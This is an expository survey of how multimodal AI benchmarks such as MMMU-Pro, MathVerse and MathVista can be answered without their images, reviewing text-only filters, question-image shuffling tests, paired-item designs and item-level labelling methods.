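Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a filter for comparing a chosen set of models. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The filter removes every question that at least one model got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the images restored. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, B-Clean removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, leaving 428.

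Much of that loss comes from lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. B-Clean would therefore discard more than half of a benchmark even if no question could be answered from its text. To estimate roughly how many questions can be answered that way, suppose the three models could work out the same 30% from the text and guessed blindly at the rest. The filter would then remove about 70% of the benchmark, close to what it did remove, and more than half of those removals would be due to lucky guesses. The real pattern is surely less tidy, since the models did not all succeed on the same questions. MMMU-Pro's rule of three models out of four, with ten tries each, discards far fewer questions because of luck but keeps more whose text contains clues.

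On the 428 remaining questions, GPT-5.1 dropped from 76.0% to 67.1% and Gemini-3-Pro from 81.0% to 72.8%, while Gemini-2.5-Pro barely changed, going from 68.0% to 68.2%. The filter also removes easy questions, so GPT-5.1's nine-point drop doesn't show how much of its score had nothing to do with vision. Questions that a well-informed solver can answer from the text tend to be easier with the picture too, and the published figures imply that GPT-5.1 got about 79% of the discarded questions right when it had the images. The remaining questions would therefore be harder even for a model that examined every figure carefully.

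The new ranking on MMMU-Pro is also weak evidence. Gemini-2.5-Pro moves ahead of GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five of the 428 questions, and the standard error of a single score with that many questions is more than two points. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores should be used only to compare the models used in the cleaning, not as absolute measures.

The B-Clean scores are good evidence that models use the images in MMMU-Pro. A model that ignored the images would give roughly the same answers with and without them, so it would do very badly on the 428 questions, since the filter kept only those it had got wrong without them. Instead, all three models got about two thirds or more of the questions right with the images.

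MicroVQA gives a very different result. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the 240 questions that remained, and Gemini-3-Pro's fell from 68.8% to 23.2%. The questions have five options, so chance is about 20%. The images helped the models little or not at all on these microscopy questions, and we would expect a score below chance if GPT-5.1 often repeated its wrong text-only answer when shown the slide. A high text-only baseline therefore goes together with neglect of the images on some benchmarks but not on others, and a result on microscopy or radiology does not transfer to a test of college subjects.

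### Why some items survive without their image

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer questions from 18 popular benchmarks without the images. Five smaller models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each answered 23,250 questions eight times from the text alone. Their accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. If chance accuracy on the MMMU questions was near the 22% for its validation set, the models could answer about 37% of them from the text without guessing.

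Yuan and colleagues then removed every item that the five models answered correctly without the image more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7% of the pool. They also removed questions that nearly all current models get right with the image, and questions with wrong or ambiguous answer keys. Only 15.7% of the MMMU items passed all three filters, but that is not the share that needs an image, because many of the others were removed for being too easy or faulty.

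The shorter test ranked 27 models almost exactly as the full pool did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, although the average score fell by about 20%. The models ranged from very small ones to the best commercial ones, so most of the ranking would be hard to change. The result still suggests that questions answerable without their image inflate scores more than they distort the order of models far apart in ability. These questions could easily change the order of two models only a few points apart.

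These counts do not tell us what it is about a question that gives the answer away. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, looked at individual cases. Their benchmark draws on Korean civil-service, technical and academic examinations, and they had already removed every question that any of four multimodal models could answer with the image. They tested two models without images, apparently on KMMMU-Adv, a still harder subset of 627 questions, since the scores with images match those they report for it. Gemini-3-Flash dropped from 45.15% to 20.43%, and GPT-5-Mini from 21.32% to 9.75%. They then read through the 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini had got right without the image, and describe four patterns:

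- The text already gives most of the conditions that decide the answer, so the image adds little.
- General knowledge of the field, or elimination of options, is enough to single out the answer.
- The form of the options or of the numbers, or the standard layout of a familiar kind of diagram, lets the solver reconstruct what the figure must show.
- In some quantitative science questions the symbols in the text determine the whole calculation, and the figure only illustrates the situation.

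Lee and colleagues conclude that a question with an image may not need it. The patterns they describe also have different implications for the score. A physics problem whose text gives every quantity still tests reasoning on text, while a question that the solver answers from the form of the numbers tests neither reasoning nor vision. The bacteriophage item from MMMU falls under the pattern of familiar diagrams.

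GPT-5-Mini's 9.75% is probably worse than blind guessing, as about four fifths of KMMMU's questions are multiple choice with a single answer. The likely reason is that Lee and colleagues discarded any question that one of their filter models got right, even by luck. One of the models used to build the hard subset was GPT-5-nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5-Mini, so the remaining questions are ones on which such models' first guess tends to be wrong. The usual chance level is therefore the wrong baseline for a benchmark built this way, and the drop from 21% to 10% is weak evidence of how many ordinary exam questions need their figures.

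### Does the image matter less on harder problems?

University mathematics might depend more on the text than school geometry does, because the problem statement is usually precise enough to stand alone. For *MathSight*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected 661 problems with figures from a company's unpublished documents, so that models were unlikely to have seen them. They redrew each figure by hand and photographed a printed copy. They then tested models on the original, the drawing and the photograph, and tested some models with no image.

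The open model Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, scored 40.85% with the original figures and 50.53% without any. Its score without figures was also higher than GPT-5's 45.39% with them. Wang and colleagues conclude that images contribute less as problems get harder and may even act as noise.

The evidence for the claim about difficulty is weak. Of the 661 problems, 603 are at graduate level and only 58 are easier, and the published results break scores down by mathematical field but not by level. Calculus makes up 82% of the set, so the result is mostly about calculus.

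The gain from removing the image should also be treated with caution. In the same experiment Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a very small model, scored 61.72% without images and 33.74% with them. Its score without images beat every larger model in the study. It is hard to believe that such a small model is the best of the group at solving these problems without the figure. A difference in how the team prompted or graded the text-only runs seems more likely, and if so, the 50.53% for Qwen3-VL is doubtful too. Versions of the two models without a vision component scored only 24% to 25% on the same problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on images gave the multimodal versions some structural knowledge that helps even without a picture. That is possible, but it would not explain why the smaller model gained so much more.

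MathSight's other main finding is that models gave nearly the same results on printed, drawn and photographed figures. GPT-5 was right on all three versions of 34% of the problems and wrong on all three versions of 48%, so its failures on these problems rarely depend on how clean the drawing is. Wang and colleagues take the similar results as a sign that models do not really see the figures. But a student who read every figure perfectly would also give the same answer to all three versions, because they contain the same information.

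### The defence from exam skill

Exam technique probably explains only part of why models answer correctly without the image. Teachers coach students to answer multiple-choice questions they cannot fully solve by eliminating options. A student may discard an option with the wrong units, a physically impossible value, or two options that amount to the same thing. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini reached some of its correct answers through elimination and knowledge of the field. Asadi and colleagues also count leaked questions and hidden statistical regularities among the causes.

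The defence is right that a high text-only baseline does not by itself show that a model cheated or memorised anything, and eliminating impossible options takes some reasoning. But if a model gets a question right by elimination, as the defence assumes, the answer is no evidence that it can read the figure or reason with it.

Exam skill also does not easily explain why GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing. A student who knows the diagram is missing should use elimination at least as readily as one who has not noticed. Either the model made less effort after being told, or part of its success without images came from something other than deliberate elimination.

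### From "answerable without the image" to "the model ignores the image"

A text-only baseline cannot by itself show that models ignore the images they receive, though critics of multimodal benchmarks sometimes draw that conclusion from it. Suppose a circuit problem gives the voltage and the resistance in both the text and the diagram. A model could take the numbers from the text, read them from the diagram, or use one source to check the other. In all three cases, it will still answer correctly if we remove the diagram. In the terms of partial information decomposition, the two sources are redundant, and removing one shows that the other is sufficient but not which one the model used when it had both.

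GPT-5.1 got about 1,315 of the MMMU-Pro questions right with images and 829 without, so it got at least 486 right only when it had the image. Several runs per question would make that minimum more reliable, because some answers would change between runs whether or not the image was there. The totals don't show whether the model used the images for the 829 questions when it had them. Asadi and colleagues claim only that accuracy on current benchmarks often cannot distinguish visual understanding from successful inference without the image, not that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid.

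They also argue that a model should refuse to answer and ask for the missing image, so giving any answer is a fault. This is fair for Phantom-0, where nothing required the model to answer. In the benchmark runs, the prompt required exactly one answer, so a model that gave one was following instructions.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) compared how two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, responded to each question with and without the image. If a model gave the same answer in very similar words both times, they labelled the response it gave with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it could not answer when it was not shown the image, they labelled the response it gave with the image "non-mirage-like". They set aside the cases in between.

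They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict the label from the numbers inside the network as it processes the question and image. If a probe succeeds, the network's internal state differs between the two kinds of response. To keep the probe from merely picking up the topic, the team reworded each question four times with GPT-4o-mini and looked for questions where one wording gave a mirage-like response and another did not. The two questions in each training pair therefore share an image and almost all of their meaning.

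On MMMU-Pro, the simplest probes did only a little better than a coin flip. Using the residual stream, the activations passed from layer to layer, they were right 65.0% of the time for Ovis and 57.8% for Qwen. A classifier given only the text of the response reached 57.7% and 54.8%. The probes did better on VQA-RAD, at 75.0% and 72.0%. A different kind of probe, given the difference between the network's state with the image and without it, reached 90.8% and 79.4% on MMMU-Pro. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the labels come from comparing the model's output in those two conditions.

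Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that models answer without the image in two ways. In some cases the model answers from the text and uses no visual information. In others it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. The researchers support this distinction by comparing benchmarks. For Ovis, the wording of an MMMU-Pro question raised the probability of the correct answer considerably, while the wording of a VQA-RAD question lowered it slightly on average. A model that answers VQA-RAD questions without the image can therefore hardly be getting the answers from the text.

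GPT-5-mini also sorted the questions by whether a person would need the image. On MMMU-Pro, it judged that a person would need the image in 1,139 of the 1,975 cases with a mirage-like response and in 1,421 of the 1,439 cases where the tested model had admitted that it could not answer. So when a model declines to answer without an image, the question almost always depends on the image, but giving the same answer with and without the image is only weak evidence that the image was unnecessary.

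If the distinction holds up, rewriting questions to remove clues would help with the first kind of failure but not the second, because a false image does not come from clues in the wording. This is still a hypothesis. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their labels as heuristic and their main result as a correlation, and the MMMU-Pro data for Ovis contain only 48 matched examples. Like the text-only baseline, the mirage-like label also does not show whether a model used the image when it had one. A model that worked out the answer from the text and then confirmed it against the figure would give the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and would count as mirage-like. To rule that out, researchers would have to alter the network's internal representation of the image while it works and see whether the answer changes, an experiment that Ben-Levi and colleagues leave to future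 work.

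## Whether an item needs text and image together

Replacing the question and the image in turn lets researchers measure two things that the text-only baseline does not: how well a model could do with only the image and the options, and how many answers depend on having the right question and the right image together.

### The shuffling test

Madaan and colleagues did this for 23 benchmarks. They gave models four versions of each benchmark and measured accuracy on each:

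1. Each question comes with its own image.
2. The question stays, but the image comes from another item picked at random.
3. The image stays, but the question comes from another item.
4. The question and the image both come from other items.

The correct answer is always the original item's, and in the printed examples the answer options are too. A model that gets the image with a mismatched question can therefore still see the options that belong to the image.

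A swapped image is an ordinary image from the same benchmark, so the swap changes only the connection between image and question. Blank images or empty questions would be simpler, but models rarely receive them and may respond erratically. To reduce the influence of any one model, the main results use the majority answer of three open Cambrian-1 models, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

If A(both), A(text), A(image) and A(none) are the accuracies in the four versions, in that order, then

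text contribution = A(text) − A(none)

image contribution = A(image) − A(none)

pairing = A(both) − A(text) − A(image) + A(none)

Madaan and colleagues compare a model's scores when only the image or only the question is swapped with its score when both are swapped. The pairing term, calculated from these three scores and the score on intact items, is the part of the score that neither text nor image explains alone. Suppose a model scores 70% on intact items, 45% with swapped images, 30% with swapped questions and 25% with both swapped. Its score on intact items is 45 points higher than its score with both swapped. The text contributes 20 of those points, the image contributes 5, and the remaining 20 appear only when the text and image belong together.

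The pairing term can also be negative. If every question repeats what its figure shows, the model may score 70% with either source alone or with both, so each source contributes 45 points and the pairing term is −45. The term behaves like synergy minus redundancy in the information decomposition described earlier.

### Results on 23 benchmarks

The table gives the accuracies (in per cent) for eight of the benchmarks, with the contributions calculated from them in points.

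| Benchmark | Intact | Image swapped | Question swapped | Both swapped | Text | Image | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 25 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| MathVista | 54 | 30 | 21 | 19 | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| ScienceQA | 39 | 37 | 24 | 19 | 18 | 5 | −3 |
| AI2D | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 | 35 | 4 | 12 |
| MMBench (English) | 84 | 37 | 72 | 31 | 6 | 41 | 6 |
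| MMStar | 50 | 23 | 34 | 24 | −1 | 10 | 17 |
| POPE | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 | 6 | 0 | 34 |

On MMMU, the question text accounts for 11 of the 18 points that the models score above the baseline. On MathVista, 22 of the 35 points above the baseline come from combining text and image, which fits its short questions. On MMMU-Pro, the text contributes only two points, so the filter against questions answerable from text alone seems to have worked for these models. But they score only 11 points above the baseline there, which leaves few points to divide between text, image and their combination. The 14% baseline suggests that the models were tested on the ten-option version.

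On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the models tested did almost as well with the wrong picture as with the right one. The text accounts for most of their accuracy on questions for grades 10 to 12.

Only four of the 23 benchmarks depended solely on the pairing of text and image. They were MME, which tests perception with yes/no questions; POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture; a set of questions about photographs from the COCO collection; and V* Bench, which asks about details in high-resolution images. None of them tests mathematics, science or chart reading.

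The list of benchmarks that need text and image together is not very stable. In another version of the paper, Madaan and colleagues put RealWorldQA, a set of spatial questions about everyday scenes, on that list and V* Bench among the benchmarks that depend on text. The conference version has them the other way round.

Averages can also hide dependence on one source. On the COCO questions, the models scored 26% whether only the image was swapped or both sources were, but this average combines opposite results on two kinds of question. On relative location, the models scored 54% with the wrong image and 32% when both sources were wrong, presumably because objects have usual positions. On counting, they scored 4% and 22%. A model that counts correctly in the wrong photograph will usually get the wrong number. A swapped image can therefore mislead a model as well as withhold information, so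 the test may understate what the question alone could provide.

### Answering from the image and the options

MMStar excludes questions that models could answer without the image. The shuffling test confirms that the text alone doesn't help the models there, but the image and options raise their accuracy by ten points. The clearest case of models doing well without the question is MMBench, a general test of image understanding. When the question was replaced by an unrelated one, they still scored 72%, only 12 points below their normal accuracy. The effect is weaker on SEED-Bench, another general test, and Q-Bench, a test of low-level vision.

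A model can answer the original question even after it has been swapped for another, because the options often reveal what it was. In one example from Madaan and colleagues, the picture shows two creatures and the options are competitive, parasitic, symbiotic and predatory. The swapped question asks where a giraffe is, but the model picks "symbiotic", the correct answer to the original question. Newer models can do this too. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a picture, the options salty, sour, sweet and none, and a question about the air temperature on a cold, rainy day, they chose "sour", although "none" was available. In one response, the model dismissed the question as a distraction.

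Madaan and colleagues conclude that designers have often replaced a text shortcut with an image shortcut. A text-only filter cannot prevent this, because it never tests the image by itself. The image shortcut does little harm to a test of image recognition, since a model that picks the option describing the picture has used perception. It is a more serious flaw in a test of reasoning, where the model gets the mark without using the problem it was supposed to solve. On the academic benchmarks, however, the effect is small. The image contributes four points on MMMU-Pro in the conference version of the paper and 1.2 points in the other version.

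### Why dependence on both sources is not reasoning

POPE comes close to what a designer of multimodal tests would want on this measure. Its questions ask whether a particular object is in the picture, to catch models that report objects that are not there. The models scored 90% on intact items and 50% to 56%, about chance, when the items were not intact. But the task only requires recognising an object, much like the earlier lamp example. It does not seem to need much reasoning either, since the smallest of the three models scored 88%.

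Swapping the question removes the task as well as any facts in the text. One MathVista item, about a racing driver's laps, asks for the mode of the numbers in a table. A solver needs the question to know what to calculate and the table to get the numbers, so the item depends on the pairing. But the question states no facts about the driver, so this is not cross-modal reasoning. MathVista's 22 points for the pairing therefore include points from items where the text only gives the task, and we cannot tell from the shuffling test how many such items there are.

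### Paired items

Designers can make a benchmark's items need both text and image from the start, instead of testing for this afterwards. Models could score well on the original VQA, a 2015 set of questions about pictures, by guessing the usual answer to each type of question. VQA v2 (2017) therefore paired each question with two images that have different answers.

When a benchmark asks the same question about two images with different answers, a solver who ignores the image gives the same answer both times and gets at most one right. If the benchmark gives credit only when both are right, that solver scores zero. Random guessing would still earn credit on a quarter of yes/no pairs, but on only one in sixteen pairs with four options. Similarly, POPE and MME ask questions with the answers "yes" and "no" about the same images, so a solver who ignores the question cannot score above 50%. A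 solver who sees only the question can still benefit from knowing which objects are common in photographs, which may be why the models reached 56% on POPE with the wrong images.

To block both shortcuts, a designer can vary both sources. The circuit question used earlier could state a battery voltage of 12 V or 24 V in the text and show a resistor of 4 Ω or 6 Ω in the diagram:

| | Diagram shows 4 Ω | Diagram shows 6 Ω |
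|---|---|---|
| Text states 12 V | 3 A | 2 A |
| Text states 24 V | 6 A | 4 A |

All four items can have the same options: 2, 3, 4 and 6 amperes. A solver who sees only the text or only the diagram can rule out two options but must guess between the other two, so neither source alone gives an expected accuracy above 50%. The set can also be used to detect item recall.

Pairs do not block every shortcut. VQA-CE and VQA-VS followed VQA v2, and Madaan and colleagues describe them as responses to shortcuts that combine cues from text and image. Answering the circuit items correctly also shows only that the model can read a label and divide. Many exam questions have no natural partner. A teacher can easily redraw a circuit, but it is much harder to find a second cartoon that changes the answer to a question about the Grange.

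### Diagnosing single items

The shuffling test evaluates whole benchmarks, whereas an item-level test would let designers keep the questions that need both text and image and discard the rest. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, under four conditions: image and question, image only, question only, and neither. All four conditions included the answer options. The prompts told the model what was missing and asked for a single letter with no explanation.

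Zhang and colleagues also had people answer the same questions, as a reference for what each item requires. They kept only items that at least two of three annotators solved when shown the whole item, and took 1,000 each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. Five annotators then answered each item from the image and options, and five others from the question and options. The image or the question counted as sufficient if at least three of the five annotators who saw it got the item right. An item is "redundant" if each source is sufficient on its own, "visual-dominant" or "textual-dominant" if only one is, and "synergistic" if neither is.

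One MMMU item asks what kind of pest is damaging a rose bud. The picture shows clusters of small insects, and anyone who knows roses would guess aphids from the text, so the item is redundant. Another item is textual-dominant because it asks which pathway produces oxaloacetate, which a biochemist associates with the Krebs cycle, and shows only a generic amino acid. The synergistic example asks which numbered point on a graph of a nerve signal marks the resting potential. As with the lap-count item, the reader needs the question to know what to look for and the graph to find it. The synergistic examples from ScienceQA and SEED-Bench work the same way.

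Each method then predicted the human label. Comparing the conditions under which the models answered correctly, which is roughly an item-level version of the shuffling test, matched the label for 50.3% of MMMU items, 35.3% of ScienceQA items and 38.8% of SEED-Bench items, against about 25% for random labelling. The best method, SRCoD, matched 54.8%, 60.7% and 68.5% respectively. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam research, to estimate each solver's ability and each item's difficulty together. It also separately estimates how each item's information is divided between text and image. SRCoD still mislabelled nearly half of the MMMU items, so a designer who used it to select individual questions would make many mistakes.

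Some of the disagreement probably comes from the human labels. Agreement among annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.56 for the image condition and 0.63 for the question condition. Guessing also adds errors. Five people guessing independently among four options have about a 10% chance that at least three are right, so about one in five items that truly need both sources would get another label by luck. The share would be much higher for the two-option questions in ScienceQA. The annotators also could not look anything up, and the initial filter removed MMMU questions that most of them could not solve, so the remaining items are likely to be easier than MMMU as a whole.

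SRCoD's labels carry over to models that were not used to fit it. Zhang and colleagues left out either all the Qwen models or all the Ministral models when fitting it to ScienceQA and SEED-Bench. On the items it labelled synergistic, the omitted models scored 11 to 23 points higher with text and image together than with the better of the two alone. The labels are therefore useful for describing groups of items, even though many individual labels are wrong.

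### The same image with different questions

A low score on a multimodal item could come from a difficult image or a difficult question. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tried to separate the two by keeping the images fixed. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, including MathVista and ScienceQA, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. One is a harder rewrite of the original question. Two combine smaller questions about details in the image, and one of these also includes the original question. For the fourth and hardest, Gemini was given only the image and told not to describe it in the question. All the new questions ask for a written answer, which another language model grades.

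All eleven models did worse on the new questions, and worst on those written from the image alone. Accuracy ranged from 39.8% to 74.3% on the original questions and from 10.0% to 42.0% on the hardest variant. The team also tested the six smaller open models without images. The table shows three of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team tested only with images.

| Model | Original, with image | Hardest variant, with image | Original, no image | Hardest variant, no image |
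|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 35.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 42.0% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 3.0% |

Singla and colleagues read the drop on the new questions as a sign that models rely on the wording of the old ones, but clues that give away the answer from the text alone can explain only a small part of it. Qwen3.5-9B lost 27 points with the image. In their control without images, it lost less than five, and it could hardly have lost more because it had scored only 8.7% on the original questions.

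Most of it probably comes from the new questions being harder. They are different questions, not rewordings of the old ones. On a five-point scale, Claude rated the average difficulty at 2.50 for the originals and 4.07 for the hardest variant, and the similarity between the two sets at only 1.31. Reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini wrote for the hardest variant, compared with 12% to 22% for the others. The original wording may still help by indicating which part of the picture to look at, an effect the control cannot detect.

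The control is more informative about answer formats. Without images, these models got between 1.5% and 9.4% of the questions right, while GPT-5.1 got 47.9% of MMMU-Pro right. The comparison is rough because the models and questions are very different, but written answers remove lucky guesses and elimination. They would also remove the image shortcut that works through the options. Madaan and colleagues recommend open-ended answers for this reason, though they note that these are harder to grade.

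They describe all 23 of their benchmarks as multiple choice, but the fully shuffled score of 0% on ChartQA and TextVQA suggests that those two had no answer options. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, the models still got 20% right when given the image with an unrelated question, perhaps by reading out the most prominent words.

### Dependence on the model

All these tests measure what a particular model does with an item, so the result can change with the model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of models that read molecular diagrams poorly. The image alone helps such models little, so an item can seem to need both sources when a chemist could answer it from the diagram and the options.

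A model with more subject knowledge should be able to answer more questions from their text, so a larger model's higher accuracy with the wrong image is weak evidence that it uses the picture less. On MMMU, the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian model scored 42% on intact items and 35% with the wrong image, while the 34-billion-parameter model scored 49% and 42%. Madaan and colleagues take such results as a sign that larger models rely more on a single source, but the gap between the two conditions was seven points for both models.

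The shuffled baseline also shifts. Qwen3-VL 8B, released in late 2025, scored only 8% on MMMU when both the text and the image were wrong, far below the 22% expected from random guessing. This is probably because newer models sometimes refuse to choose when no answer fits, so shuffling does not fully avoid refusals. The text contributes 27 points for Qwen3-VL when measured against this baseline, but only 13 when measured against random guessing.

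The full shuffling test covered only open models with up to 34 billion parameters, which are far from the best. Miao and colleagues tested both open models and stronger ones on items that they wrote or selected to need text and image together, some of them from EMMA and MMMU-Pro. On the 100 such items in the smaller version of MIBench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% and GPT-5.1 71%, while open models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 25% and 53%. With so few items, each score has a standard error of four or five points, but the gap is much larger. Strong models can evidently combine text and image far better than the models in the shuffling test.

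Newer models can also do more without the image. On MMMU-Pro, the question contributed two points for the Cambrian models, whereas GPT-5.1 scored 23 points above chance with no image. The two tests differ in method and in the number of options, but the contrast is large enough to show that one generation of models may need both text and image on a benchmark where the next does not.

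## Moving information from the text into the diagram

Withholding or swapping an image removes information from a problem. A less drastic test keeps the information but moves some of it from the text into the diagram. If a model reads diagrams as well as it reads text, its score should hardly change. Zhang and colleagues built MathVerse around this test.

A pilot study tested six models, including GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro, on 40 random problems from each of three existing benchmarks (MathVista, MMMU and GeoQA, a set of geometry problems), after deleting any text that repeated what the diagram showed. Most of the models did much worse than on the original problems, and even worse than when they had the full text and no diagram. A score on 40 problems has a standard error of up to eight points, so the pilot could show that the effect was large but could not measure it precisely.

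### Six versions of one problem

For MathVerse, annotators sorted the text of each problem into three kinds of information. Descriptive information is visible in the diagram at a glance, such as which points lie on which lines. Implicit properties, such as two lines being perpendicular, take a closer look to see. Essential conditions are measurements or formulas that the original diagram does not show, such as the length of a side. The annotators then deleted some of this text or drew it into the diagram. The table shows all six versions of a made-up problem.

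| Version | Typed text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | In triangle ABC, D is a point on side BC, and a line joins A to D. AD is perpendicular to BC. AB = 10, BD = 6 and DC = 15. How long is AC? | The triangle |
| Text-lite | AD is perpendicular to BC. AB = 10, BD = 6 and DC = 15. How long is AC? | The triangle |
| Text-only | Same as text-dominant | None |
| Vision-intensive | AB = 10, BD = 6 and DC = 15. How long is AC? | The triangle |
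| Vision-dominant | AD is perpendicular to BC. How long is AC? | The triangle with the three lengths marked |
| Vision-only | Almost nothing | The triangle with the lengths marked and the remaining text printed on it |

The answer is 17 in every version. Pythagoras' theorem gives AD = 8 from the triangle on one side, then AC from the triangle on the other. The versions require the same subject knowledge and calculation, and differ only in where the solver finds the facts.

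The 2,612 problems have 15,672 versions. Of these, 1,746 problems cover plane geometry, 534 cover functions and 332 cover solid geometry. Slightly more than half of the problems come from existing datasets, and the rest from public question sites. The published scores use a random subset of 788 problems.

### Scores by version in 2024

The table shows how often the main models of early 2024 and ten college students got the final answer right. Random guessing scores 12.4%.

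| Version | Students | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro | Qwen-VL-Max | InternLM-XComposer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 71.2% | 54.7% | 26.3% | 30.7% | 22.3% |
| Text-lite | 70.9% | 41.4% | 23.5% | 26.1% | 17.0% |
| Text-only | 41.7% | 48.7% | 27.3% | 28.9% | 16.5% |
| Vision-intensive | 61.4% | 34.9% | 23.0% | 24.1% | 15.7% |
| Vision-dominant | 68.3% | 34.4% | 22.3% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| Vision-only | 66.7% | 31.6% | 22.2% | 21.4% | 11.0% |

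These models are long out of date, but their results shaped how people interpreted later benchmarks. The best-known finding is that some models did better without the diagram. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max scored 5.1 points higher without it, and the open model InternLM-XComposer2 scored 5.6 points higher. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models encoded diagrams so badly that including them led the models to fail problems they could solve from the text alone.

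The table shows the opposite for both models. Qwen-VL-Max dropped from 30.7% to 28.9% without the diagram, and InternLM-XComposer2 from 22.3% to 16.5%. The reported gains are in MathVerse's step-based score. GPT-4 first picks out the key steps of a solution without seeing the question, and GPT-4V then marks each one as right or wrong:

score = 0.7 × (share of steps marked right) + 0.3 × (1 if the final answer is right, 0 if not)

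The steps include identifying parts of the figure. The two scores may disagree because a model without a diagram has fewer chances to get these steps wrong and can copy correct statements from the text. Its steps may therefore look better even when it answers fewer questions correctly. The marking is also noisy. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *MathFlow*, repeated it five times on their own problems and got unstable results, which they attributed to GPT's role in extracting the steps.

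The contrast with the students is stronger evidence. They lost almost nothing when the description was removed from the text, but 29.5 points when the diagram was removed. GPT-4V lost 13.3 points without the description and only 6.0 without the diagram. The students evidently got the layout from the diagram, while GPT-4V depended much more on the written description. The 6.0-point drop is uncertain, because the text of the MathVerse paper gives GPT-4V's text-only accuracy as 41.1% instead of 48.7%. If 41.1% is right, GPT-4V lost about as much without the diagram as without the description, but the contrast with the students remains.

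### Newer models on the same versions

*Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models with a second model that checks their steps, gives scores by version for several models from 2024 and 2025.

| Version | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 61.2% | 65.2% | 70.9% | 58.4% |
| Text-lite | 52.9% | 55.3% | 57.0% | 48.6% |
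| Text-only | 54.7% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 47.1% |
| Vision-intensive | 46.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 45.1% |
| Vision-dominant | 47.0% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 44.4% |
| Vision-only | 36.9% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 37.7% |

All four models scored 5 to 11 points higher with the diagram than without it, so the idea that diagrams do more harm than good no longer fits the results. But the models still rely on the description in the text. Deleting it lowered their scores by 8 to 14 points, compared with 0.3 points for the students.

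The vision-only scores are harder to believe. Claude 4 Sonnet dropped 34 points between the vision-dominant and vision-only versions, to not far above chance, although the only change was moving a sentence or two into the image. An eight-billion-parameter open model scored twice as high. The cause seems more likely to be a problem with the set-up than an inability to read. The nearly empty prompt may not have made it clear that the image contained a question.

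Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on FlowVerse, their own set of 2,000 exam problems, also in six versions. They add hints, which are intermediate conclusions from the worked solution. In the triangle problem, a hint might be that AD = 8. With the full text, GPT-5 scored about the same with the diagram (68.1%) as without it (69.2%). Moving the essential facts from the text into the diagram lowered its score by 5.0 points, and moving the hints there as well lowered it by another 4.2. Deleting the hints altogether lowered it by 22.0 points.

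For GPT-5, then, working out the intermediate conclusion was a much bigger obstacle than finding facts in a picture. But some of the conclusions in the hints come from combining what the diagram shows with a theorem, so a model may miss one because it misread the figure or because it did not think of the theorem.

An overall score hides the differences between versions of a problem. A nine-billion-parameter model reached 82.4% on MathVerse-mini in 2026, but we cannot tell from that score whether its remaining errors come from the versions with little text or are spread evenly over all of them.

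### What changes at each step

A drop in accuracy between two versions of a problem can come from reading the printed text, reading the diagram or reasoning with what the model has read. A comparison can separate these causes only if the versions differ in one way. MathVerse's six versions are closer to a tree than a single sequence. Text-only and text-lite each differ from text-dominant in one way. Vision-intensive and vision-dominant are both variations on text-lite and differ from each other in two ways. Vision-only is derived from vision-dominant.

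Zhang and colleagues mostly compare neighbouring versions in this tree, which is the right approach. Even so, a step meant to change one thing may change more than that for the solver. The students' scores are a useful check, since a step that only moves information should barely lower a competent reader's score.

| Step | Change | Students lost | GPT-4V lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant to text-lite | Description deleted | 0.3 | 13.3 |
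| Text-dominant to text-only | Diagram deleted | 29.5 | 6.0 |
| Text-lite to vision-intensive | Property deleted | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Text-lite to vision-dominant | Measurements moved into the diagram | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Vision-dominant to vision-only | Remaining text moved into the image | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Deleting the description is the easiest step to interpret. The students' scores hardly changed, so the diagram must have carried the same information, and GPT-4V's loss reflects some weakness in getting that information from the picture. We can't tell from this whether the model failed to see that D lies on BC, or saw it and failed to use it. Recall may also play a part, because a model that remembers a problem partly by its wording may not recognize it when the wording changes, and more than half of MathVerse's problems were already public in other datasets.

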